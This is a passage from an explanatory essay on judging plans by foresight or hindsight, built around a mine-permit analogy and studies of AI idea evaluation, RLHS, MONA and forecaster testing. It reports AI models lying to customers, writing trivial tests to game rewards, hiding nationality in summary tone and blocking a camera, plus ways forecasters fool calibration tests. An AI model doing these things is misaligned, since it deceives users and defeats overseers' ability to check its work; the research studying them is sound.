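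The rule probably looks better in hindsight than it would have at the time. Kuipers and colleagues rated each mine's rock by the highest potential reported in any of its documents, including some that companies or agencies prepared after the pollution began. The original Zortman and Landusky statements, for instance, contained no tests that could have put the mine in the high-risk group. The rule would work only if the agency required those tests before granting the permit.

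## How well people and AI models judge proposals before they are carried out

Research proposals are easier to study than plans for mines because experts can rate an idea on paper, someone else can try it within a few months, and an experimenter can arrange this for dozens of ideas at once.

A direct test of premise 4 would give the same proposals to two groups of judges, one that could have come up with them and one that couldn't, and compare each group's verdicts with the outcomes. Nobody seems to have run that full experiment, but several studies include parts of it.

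### Ideas that looked better on paper

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested 43 ideas for getting better results from language models. Researchers had written 19 of them, and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had written the other 24. Experts had already rated the ideas from 1 to 10 without knowing who wrote which. Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and gave each a random idea from their preferred topics. The researchers had three months to test the idea and write a short paper, and spent 103 hours on average. Another 58 experts rated the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

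| Average score | Human ideas before testing | After | AI ideas before testing | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the tests, the experts preferred the AI ideas on every measure. Afterwards, the human ideas were slightly ahead, although that lead could be due to chance. The AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores, and that difference is much harder to attribute to chance. In six projects, the researchers had replaced human raters with automatic ones to save money, but leaving those projects out didn't change the result.

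The first scores were also a poor guide to which ideas within each group would do well. The correlation between expected and actual effectiveness, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, was 0.17 for the AI ideas and 0.02 for the human ones. With about 20 ideas in each group, neither figure is reliably different from 0. Disagreements among the reviewers may have hidden some real foresight, because the second reviewers had seen the results but their scores were still opinions.

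The reviewers' comments suggest one reason for the poor match. Before the tests, they often assumed that a method would work and rated how interesting that would be. One wrote, "This is pretty hard to predict", and then described how good the paper would be if the experiments succeeded. Later reviewers complained about problems such as heavy computing requirements and missing comparisons with earlier methods, some of which a careful reader could have spotted in the proposal. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that doesn't exist, which checking its critical assumptions would have revealed.

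The first reviewers were capable of producing the human ideas themselves, and several had written ideas for the same project. So a gap in knowledge between planner and reviewer doesn't explain why the reviewers were so bad at predicting which human ideas would work.

In *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success Is Hard*, David McKenzie and Dario Sansone (2019) followed entrants in a Nigerian business plan competition. The judges' scores did not correlate with whether a business survived, or with its employment, sales or profits three years later. A few facts about the entrants, such as their age, ability and line of business, were somewhat predictive. But simple statistical models predicted poorly overall, and machine learning was not noticeably better.

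McKenzie and Sansone didn't compare judges who could have written a good plan with judges who couldn't. Their results, like those for the human research ideas, weaken premise 5 more than they support premise 4. If nobody can foresee which businesses will succeed, the plan's writer may predict no better than the judge.

### Choosing the better of two ideas

Comparing two ideas may be easier than scoring one, and the judgments can be checked more objectively. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods that published papers had compared on the same tests. Judges read descriptions of both methods, without the results, and predicted which had performed better on more of the tests.

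Twenty-five researchers judged 45 difficult pairs, five researchers to each topic. Most had published on the topic they judged, so they could plausibly have come up with similar ideas. Their majority verdict was right for 22 pairs (48.9%), which is no better than guessing.

The best researcher on each topic did better, and these five people were right 60.0% of the time overall. But Wen and colleagues picked them by their scores on the same pairs. If five people per topic had guessed by tossing coins, the best on each topic would have averaged about 69%, so the 60.0% is no evidence that some of the researchers had foresight.

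Ordinary AI models didn't do well either, even with a tool for searching earlier papers. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, scored 51.9% on the full set of 1,585 pairs. That score probably understates the model's ability, because each model judged every pair twice, with the order of the ideas swapped, and a change of answer counted as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would score only 25%.

Wen and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 earlier comparisons, and its score on the full set of 1,585 pairs rose to 77%, which is too high to be luck. On the researchers' 45 pairs it got 29 right (64.4%), seven more than the researchers did. That lead is too small to establish how much better the model was than the researchers.

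The same training helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, much less: it improved only from 45.0% to 53.7%. Wen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 did better because it reasoned better and knew more recent research. This is good evidence for the graded version of the argument, since the judge that knew more made fewer mistakes. But in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), cheaper models trained on past results predicted as well as frontier models or better. Experience of how earlier proposals turned out can apparently make up for some lack of knowledge.

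The trained GPT-4.1 picks an idea without giving a reviewer reasons. When Wen and colleagues trained it to write out its reasoning first, its accuracy was only about 48%. To test whether it was relying on superficial patterns, they checked 289 possible shortcuts, such as favouring the more mathematical idea. It still averaged 68.5% accuracy on the pairs where a shortcut would have given the wrong answer. The human experts were often misled by mathematically complex ideas that didn't work.

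Wen and colleagues also tried their system on 33 comparisons from unpublished projects by Si and colleagues. It got 21 right, but random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. They didn't test whether the system could produce ideas as good as the ones it judged. If it couldn't, it would be an example of what Christiano expects, a reviewer that recognises good work it could not have produced.

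*LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* tested whether AI models could tell which papers would gain citations fastest, and models from 2025 did poorly. Citations partly measure how much attention a paper gets, so a model could fail this test and still be good at predicting which methods work.

### Agreement with experts and agreement with results

Many proposals have no result to compare a judgment with, so researchers compare it with the judgment of experts instead. These two measures can produce very different scores. If every hydrologist wrongly assumed that 900 litres a second would stay in the river, a model that agreed with them would score perfectly and still be wrong about the mine. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, a model that always sided with the majority of researchers would have scored 100% for agreement and 48.9% for prediction.

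Some tests fall between the two. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned 1,099 papers submitted to an AI conference back into proposals, then labelled each proposal with the reviewers' soundness scores. Those scores are expert opinions, but the reviewers had some hindsight because they had read the finished papers.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) relied on agreement alone to measure how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research, where it is often hard to establish what worked. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

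Two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time before discussion and 49% afterwards. But when a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion, others agreed with that researcher's preference 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues kept only these confident judgments, and only for pairs of proposals that the researcher had scored at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answers 77% of the time. This estimate applies to fairly clear cases, not to safety proposals in general.

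The highest-scoring AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the chosen answers 60% of the time. No other model did reliably better than guessing, though each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although it was then among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

In the comments under *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers had discussed their judgments and the models hadn't. Baig's team conceded that it might be fairer to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which may not be enough for a considered opinion.

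TASTE can show whether a model could stand in for these researchers when somebody wants their opinion, but not whether the proposals they preferred would lead to better research, because nobody carried the proposals out. A model that could foresee the results perfectly would lose points whenever the researchers were wrong.

The labels also combine predictions with values. Baig and colleagues examined the researchers' discussions and attributed 23% of the disagreements to different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work in new situations. They attributed another 21% to differences in the weight given to importance, novelty and practicality. A model might therefore disagree with a label because its predictions differ or because it weighs these qualities differently, and readers can't tell which from the score.

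Some of the models' mistakes would be mistakes by any standard. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points, although order has no bearing on which is better. Fable 5 also did badly on pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. It agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, but given its overall rate of agreement, it must have agreed on only about a quarter of the other 18. On those 18, models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised their agreement with the researchers on these pairs by 17 percentage points.

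### Judges that could have written the proposals

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in TASTE and was also one of the judges. It had exactly the planner's knowledge, but it couldn't reliably pick the proposals that the expert researchers preferred. Claude Opus 5, a later and generally more capable model that probably knows more than the planner, also scored near chance.

The test was unusually hard for Opus 4.6, however. The researchers had used it to write 80 proposals for each question and then discard most of them. It had already rated the remaining ones highly, so it may have had little basis for telling them apart. If it had overrated a proposal when choosing which to keep, it would probably overrate it again as a judge.

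None of these studies had a planner that clearly understood the subject better than its human judges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ideas impressed the experts more than their colleagues' did, but held up worse when carried out, so it was hardly the better-informed planner that premise 5 describes. The studies show that experts can be bad at judging work in their own field, but not how much worse they would do with a planner who knew far more.

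AI models have done much better when they could learn from results along the way. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research while another AI ran each experiment and reported back. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score, although the estimate of its advantage ranges from 1.15 to 4.37 times. Models in this test could design a better experiment after a bad one failed, whereas the judges of the safety proposals and business plans could not revise their judgments after seeing results.

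## Judging plans by results instead of predictions

Sherburn's models had access to the results of one experiment before designing the next. A reviewer who could also wait for results would need much less foresight. She could measure how much sulfate a mine adds to a river instead of predicting it.

A reviewer gives hindsight feedback after someone has observed or simulated a plan's results. Unlike a reviewer giving foresight feedback, she doesn't have to make the prediction that premise 2 requires. She only has to evaluate an outcome, which Gao thought was much easier.

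A mine's results arrive years after the agency has granted the permit, too late to inform that decision. They can still help train the planner or show whether the agency should trust the planner's next plan. To judge the current plan with hindsight, the reviewer needs a simulation of its results.

### Simulated hindsight

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of feedback by training small language models as shop assistants. A customer could buy one of three products, such as televisions, or nothing. The assistant could see eight features of each product, but the customer had to ask about them. The customer had one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and in some versions also wanted the lowest price. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and rated the assistants.

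The researchers also calculated how well the customer had really done. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,000 when the cheapest suitable product was $800 scored 0.8.

Training an assistant on ratings that customers gave straight after the conversation made the customers happier but left them worse off. One assistant, based on Llama-2-7B, ended with an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' true score was −0.71. In one conversation, a customer wanted an 8K television. An assistant trained this way said the cheapest set, at $1,010, was 8K, although its description didn't give the resolution, and the customer bought it.

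Liang and colleagues then trained assistants on ratings that customers gave after learning from a simulation whether their purchase met the requirement. The average rating for Llama-2-7B was lower, at 0.41, but the true score rose to 0.18. In the television example, an assistant trained with hindsight recommended a $1,438 set that really was 8K.

The researchers also tested two assistants based on Llama-3-8B on 200 people, who chose from prepared questions and read prepared replies.

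| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People couldn't tell from the conversation which assistant was better, but they could once they knew what they had bought. This supports Gao's view that outcomes are easier to judge than plans, at least when the planner can influence what the reviewer expects.

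### Whose model runs the simulation

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation can come from the AI's own world model. An assistant trained on immediate ratings can score better by making the customer too optimistic. But if the simulation doesn't take the conversation as input, a false claim about a television can't change the simulated result, so the assistant gains nothing by lying, even if the simulation is wrong. When Llama-2-7B simulated the results, its predictions were less accurate than the larger model's, but the true score was still 0.12.

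The argument depends on the simulation's errors being independent of what the assistant says. That is plausible in a shop, where the simulation includes the customer's purchase but not the sales talk. Independence is harder to arrange for a mine, because the simulation has to include the plan. A planner that tries thousands of designs may find one that the simulation overrates, without lying or tampering with the simulation. The optimizer's curse then applies to the simulation's errors as it did to the reviewer's.

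Simulated hindsight also can't reveal anything the model doesn't contain. If the company hasn't heard about the farmers' pumps, it will simulate a river with too much water, and the official will judge the plan by a result that won't happen. She still gains from using the company's model if it is better than hers. But whether a television is 8K is a simple fact, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for long, complicated chains of cause and effect.

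### Rewarding only what the reviewer can foresee

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take nearly the opposite approach. They worry that an AI trained on results will find a plan that people don't understand and that only appears to succeed. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it gives each action credit for the rewards that follow. It chooses the action that maximises

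reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the reward after that + …,

where γ discounts the future. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces everything after the first term:

reward now + the overseer's approval.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, which the overseer must make without seeing the action's results. The AI can still learn to make long plans, but only by taking steps whose value the overseer can foresee.

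In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave it room to improve. An AI judge rewarded the tests for being correct but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that made the program trivial to write. When the problem was to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, with a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged.

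Training rewarded each step in the same way for both models, but it gave the MONA model no credit for making the later task easier and so did not encourage this. The MONA model earned a lower reward in training than the ordinary model, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested what happens when approval depends on results. A model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only its summaries. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while finances did so only 70% of the time. The model received +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so if it ignored nationality it could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

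Ordinary training produced a higher score than was possible without using nationality, because the model had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA scored about as well as a model could without that information. But when approval depended on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading each summary, the hidden signals returned, even though the training was still short-sighted.

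### The price of foresight

MONA is consistent with much of the argument that a weak reviewer can't judge a strong planner's plans. It trains the planner to avoid plans the reviewer can't follow, so some very good plans are lost. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move looked like a mistake to top players, who understood how good it was only after the game. It would have been difficult, if not impossible, for a program trained with MONA to learn the move, because no human overseer would have approved it.

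How much MONA reduces performance depends on the overseer's foresight. Farquhar and colleagues proved that with perfect foresight it doesn't reduce performance at all. They also proved that an AI does at least as well as an expert if its approval comes from accurate estimates of how well that expert would do from each point onwards. They advised against using the method on the systems of early 2025, because the harm those systems could do was still limited.

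| Kind of plan | Foresight feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Good, but the reviewer can't see why | Rejects it | Rewards it |
| Looks good, but turns out visibly badly | Rewards it | Rejects it |
| Does harm and hides the evidence | Rewards it only if each step looks useful to the reviewer | Rewards it |

An agency that scores plans by the noon reading would give its highest score to the plan that stores the mine's water by day and releases it at night. An official using foresight would ask what the storage pond was for, and might refuse it if nobody could give her a good reason. She could still be misled if the company falsely told her that the pond was for settling mud. MONA prevents schemes that need several steps to work together, but it doesn't prevent a single step that misleads the overseer.

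Farquhar and colleagues see *RLHS* as a remedy for flattery, which takes only one step, but argue that hindsight doesn't prevent longer schemes. For future systems much more capable than people, they consider it safer to judge plans by foresight and find other ways to prevent single-step deception. Their reasoning is strongest where a hidden failure would be disastrous. Where failures are minor and obvious, rejecting every plan the reviewer doesn't understand would waste many good ones.

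### Passing a test without knowing anything

A reviewer could also judge the planner by its record. If a company's earlier forecasts were accurate, perhaps she can trust the next one without knowing any chemistry. A common test is whether the forecaster is calibrated, meaning that breaches happen in about 10% of the cases where it predicted a 10% chance, about 30% where it predicted 30%, and so on.

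Calibrated forecasts can be useless. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster correctly alternates between a 100% and a 0% chance of rain, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but their Brier scores differ. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 for rain, 0 for none), so the first forecaster scores a perfect 0 and the second scores 0.25.

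Foster and Hart recommend the Brier score for identifying experts. But if rain were as random as a coin toss, no forecaster could do better than 0.25 in the long run. A reviewer who doesn't know how predictable rain is can't tell whether a score of 0.25 is poor or the best possible.

*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) shows that an informed expert can pass a calibration test while hiding some of what it knows, by giving the same forecast for cases with different risks. Suppose half of a company's mines each have a 5% chance of breaching the sulfate limit and the other half each have a 25% chance. If the company forecasts 15% for all of them, its forecasts are calibrated. The official's break-even point is 20%, so she approves every mine, including the half she should have refused.

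Some tests are easy to pass with no knowledge. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, describe one that compares the average forecast with how often the event happened. The forecaster starts with 50%, then forecasts 100% whenever its forecasts so far have been too low on average and 0% whenever they have been too high. The total error never exceeds half an event, so after 100 months the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the actual frequency, whatever the river does.

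Testing for full calibration would expose this trick, because the river would sometimes breach the limit when the forecast was 0%. But *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that a forecaster who can choose forecasts partly at random can get arbitrarily close to full calibration on any sequence of events. *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) extended the problem beyond calibration by showing that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that doesn't reject a forecaster who knows the true probabilities.

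Olszewski and Sandroni found that some tests can't be fooled if they require a whole theory in advance. The company would have to state what it would predict after every possible history of the river, including histories that never happen, and the test would use these extra predictions. But in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (2009), they showed that no test can be sure of exposing a strategic forecaster by a fixed deadline if the forecaster may propose any theory.

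These are worst cases, in which the forecaster knows the test and designs its forecasts to pass it, which could take an enormous amount of computing. The results show that a good record isn't proof of knowledge when the forecaster has set out to build that record. Other good records may still be useful evidence.

### Comparing rival forecasters

A reviewer can do better if she has two forecasters to compare. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) proves that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify that expert within a fixed time, to any desired degree of precision. *On Comparison Of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017) adds that if the test doesn't identify the informed expert, the other one must have been making similar forecasts, so choosing wrongly would matter less.

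The test uses the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one expert predicted what happened than another. Suppose a company gives each of 20 similar mines a 10% chance of polluting, and a rival says 30%. Each mine that pollutes multiplies the ratio in the rival's favour by 0.3 ÷ 0.1, or 3, and each clean one divides it by 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.29. If 6 of the 20 pollute, the ratio is 3⁶ ÷ 1.29¹⁴, or roughly 20 to 1 in favour of the rival. An official can calculate this without knowing why any of the mines polluted.

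*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes checking each expert's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts. If the company said 15% for every mine and a rival correctly said 5% for some and 25% for others, the official could look only at the mines where the rival had said 25%. About a quarter of them would have breached the limit, which would show that the company's 15% was wrong for that group. An expert who knows the true probabilities is guaranteed to pass, whatever the others forecast.

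Comparing two forecasters can't make up for knowledge that neither has. If both have overlooked the farmers' pumps, the test will at best pick the less wrong one. Kavaler and Smorodinsky also show that a test that never picks the wrong expert must sometimes be inconclusive.

A reviewer who knows something about the subject can test a single forecaster more effectively. Stewart showed that testing generally works if the tester starts with beliefs about which probabilities are plausible and accepts a small risk of rejecting a true expert. So even judging a planner by its record can require some knowledge of the world, though much less than forecasting does.

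Another option is to make the planner bet on its own forecast. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the test with a contract whose payment depends on the outcome. Suppose a permit is worth 50 to the company, and the agency requires a deposit of 250 that the company loses if the river exceeds the limit. The company expects to gain only if it thinks the chance of a breach is below 20%. If it pays the deposit, the official can infer that it believes this, but the company may be mistaken.

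### Only the chosen plan produces results

If an agency approves one mine design and rejects another, it will never find out how the rejected one would have performed. The shop assistants exploited the same kind of missing information. One customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the shop had one for $770. The assistant trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model was suitable. The simulation showed the customer that the $950 dishwasher had the racks, but it didn't show anything about the products left in the shop.

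The same gap causes problems for decision markets, which collect predictions from many people. Traders bet on how well each plan would turn out, and the agency chooses the plan that the market rates highest. It pays out bets on that plan according to the results, but has to refund bets on the other plans because nobody will ever know which of those bets were right.

The refunds can make it profitable to mislead the agency. Suppose design A is correctly priced at an 80% chance of keeping the river clean, and design B is priced at 40%, but one trader knows that B's chance is really 70%. If he only bets on B until its price reaches 70%, the agency still chooses A and refunds his money. If he also bets against A until its price falls to 60%, the agency chooses B. It refunds his bets against A, and he can expect a profit on B because he bought it for less than it was worth. The agency gets the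 worse design unless other traders correct A's price in time. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, two computer scientists, analysed this weakness of decision markets in 2010.

The agency could fix the incentive by occasionally choosing a design at random, so that every bet had some chance of counting. But it would then sometimes have to build a mine it believed was worse. Risking a worse choice might be tolerable for the colour of a website button, but it is hard to justify when the choice affects a river.

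### Results that come too late

Liang and colleagues' theory includes a formula for how much a reviewer can miss by looking only N steps ahead. When she compares two plans, her error is at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (best reward − worst reward) ÷ (1 − γ).

If each year is worth between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.95, a plan that runs indefinitely is worth at most 20. A reviewer who looks 10 years ahead could misjudge the difference between two plans by up to 11.4, while one who looks 50 years ahead could be wrong by at most 1.5. If a mine starts to leak in its thirtieth year, ten years of excellent results may be nearly useless for judging the plan.

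Waiting also means accepting whatever harm the plan does in the meantime. Farquhar and colleagues explain that letting an AI system make mistakes and then correcting them works only if someone notices that the system did something bad, finds a correction that works, and is able to replace the system, all before the damage becomes serious. An agency that finds sulfate in the river may be able to make the company build a treatment plant, but it can't put the exposed rock back as it was. In the case Yudkowsky describes, the first serious failure kills everyone, so nobody is left to learn from it.

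### Results that can mislead

A plan can also score well because nobody measured the harm, or because the planner interfered with the measurement. In another of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a simulated agent was supposed to push one block into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected the block going in. Ordinary training taught the agent to put a block in front of the camera and then push both blocks into the hole, which doubled its reward. More results of the same kind wouldn't have exposed the problem, as with the imaginary SmartVault, whose camera could show a diamond that was no longer there.

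A reviewer may learn little about rare disasters even from honest measurements. If 1 in 100 of a planner's plans is disastrous, the planner has about a 60% chance of completing 50 plans without a disaster (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). The reviewer would have to watch about 300 plans to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster.

The results of small plans are a poor guide to a large plan that can fail in new ways. One such failure can outweigh all the earlier successes, as when fifty small plans gain 1 each and the large one hits a mine worth −400. A planner that wants approval for a large plan also has a reason to behave well until it gets it.

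Approving a plan in stages can limit the damage. Farquhar and colleagues recommend keeping each step well below the size at which an AI could do unacceptable harm at once. The agency could likewise let the company dig a small pit, watch the river for five years and then decide about the rest. But the sulfide-rich rock is in the east wall of the full-sized pit. If the small pit doesn't reach it, the river will stay clean and the official will learn nothing about the danger she most needs to understand.
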